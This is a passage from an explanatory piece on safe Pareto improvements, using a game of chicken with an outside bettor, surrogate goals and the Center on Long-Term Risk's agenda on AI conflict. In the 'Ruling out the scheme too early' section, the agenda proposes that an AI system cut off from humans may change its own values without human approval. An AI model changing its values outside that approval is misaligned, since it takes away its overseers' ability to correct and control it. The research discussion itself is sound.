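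The drivers can also bring in an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this could work if the players can pay each other and an outside bettor. Payments between the two drivers alone aren't enough in the standard table, but with a bettor they could do this:

1. The drivers agree that both will swerve whatever they write down, which gives them 14 points in total.
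2. They also agree that each will end up with the payoff for what they wrote. If one writes "straight" and the other "swerve", they keep 9 and 3. If both write "straight", they keep nothing.
3. The bettor gets whatever is left over. This is 2 points if one driver wins, 14 if both write "straight", and nothing if both write "swerve".
4. Before they write anything, the drivers sell the bettor the right to the leftover points and split the price.

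If the drivers write "straight" 40% of the time, that right is worth 3.2 points on average. A bettor who pays full value for it gives each driver 1.6 points, which raises each driver's average from 5.4 to 7. Nobody crashes, but each driver still has the same reasons as before to be careful about writing "straight".

The scheme needs a bettor who can't influence the drivers, since he gains most when both write "straight". The drivers must also be able to pay. If a collision were worth −100, two drivers who both wrote "straight" would each have to pay him 107 points after swerving safely. A government that owed the equivalent of a lost war would probably refuse, and no court could make it pay.

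### Higher demands

All these schemes should leave the players better off if they don't change their demands in response. But a driver who knows that a clash will be harmless may demand more.

Suppose the drivers choose their default plans knowing that their programs will replace any collision with an outcome worth 3 to each. If the other driver plans to swerve, going straight is worth 9 and swerving is worth 7. If the other plans to go straight, both choices are worth 3. Planning to go straight is therefore never worse than planning to swerve. If both drivers plan to go straight, each gets 3, compared with an average of 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium without the scheme.

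If a more generous replacement gives both drivers 7 in place of a collision, both still plan to go straight, but each ends up with 7. In the standard table, once the drivers have raised their demands, they are better off than in the old mixed equilibrium only if the replacement is worth more than 5.4 to each. That is easy to arrange for identical drivers but harder for two governments that disagree about what replacement would be fair.

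The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda treats this as an open problem. It suggests that a side should take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and it considers two definitions of this condition. One requires the other side to make the same demands whether or not the first side takes part. The second definition is stricter about planning ahead and requires the other side to make the same demands whether or not it expected the first side to take part.

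The order of decisions may also matter. If Alice adopts her surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to bargain, she will really care about the sphere when she decides. If she decides how firmly to bargain first, she knows that Bob's threats will soon be harmless by her present standards, so she may refuse too often. That gives Bob a reason not to cooperate.

### Ruling out the scheme too early

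A commitment made for other reasons can rule out these schemes before anyone has considered them, just as a driver who has thrown away his steering wheel can't renegotiate. In the agenda's example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then cut it off from all humans, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when it most needed one. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach anyone to ask.

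According to the agenda, AI systems capable of fighting such a war would probably work all this out for themselves, but they or their developers might make a binding mistake first. Part of the plan is therefore to test current models for reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to begin these tests and what should count as a clear failure. The rest of the plan is to study how such mistakes could happen, explain the danger to AI companies, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI systems, though current models are mostly poor at it.

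*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers may find it easier to agree than the systems they build would, because the developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. This is a reason to make the arrangements early. But the agenda also warns that training a model to avoid rash commitments could make it slow to accept the commitments these arrangements need.
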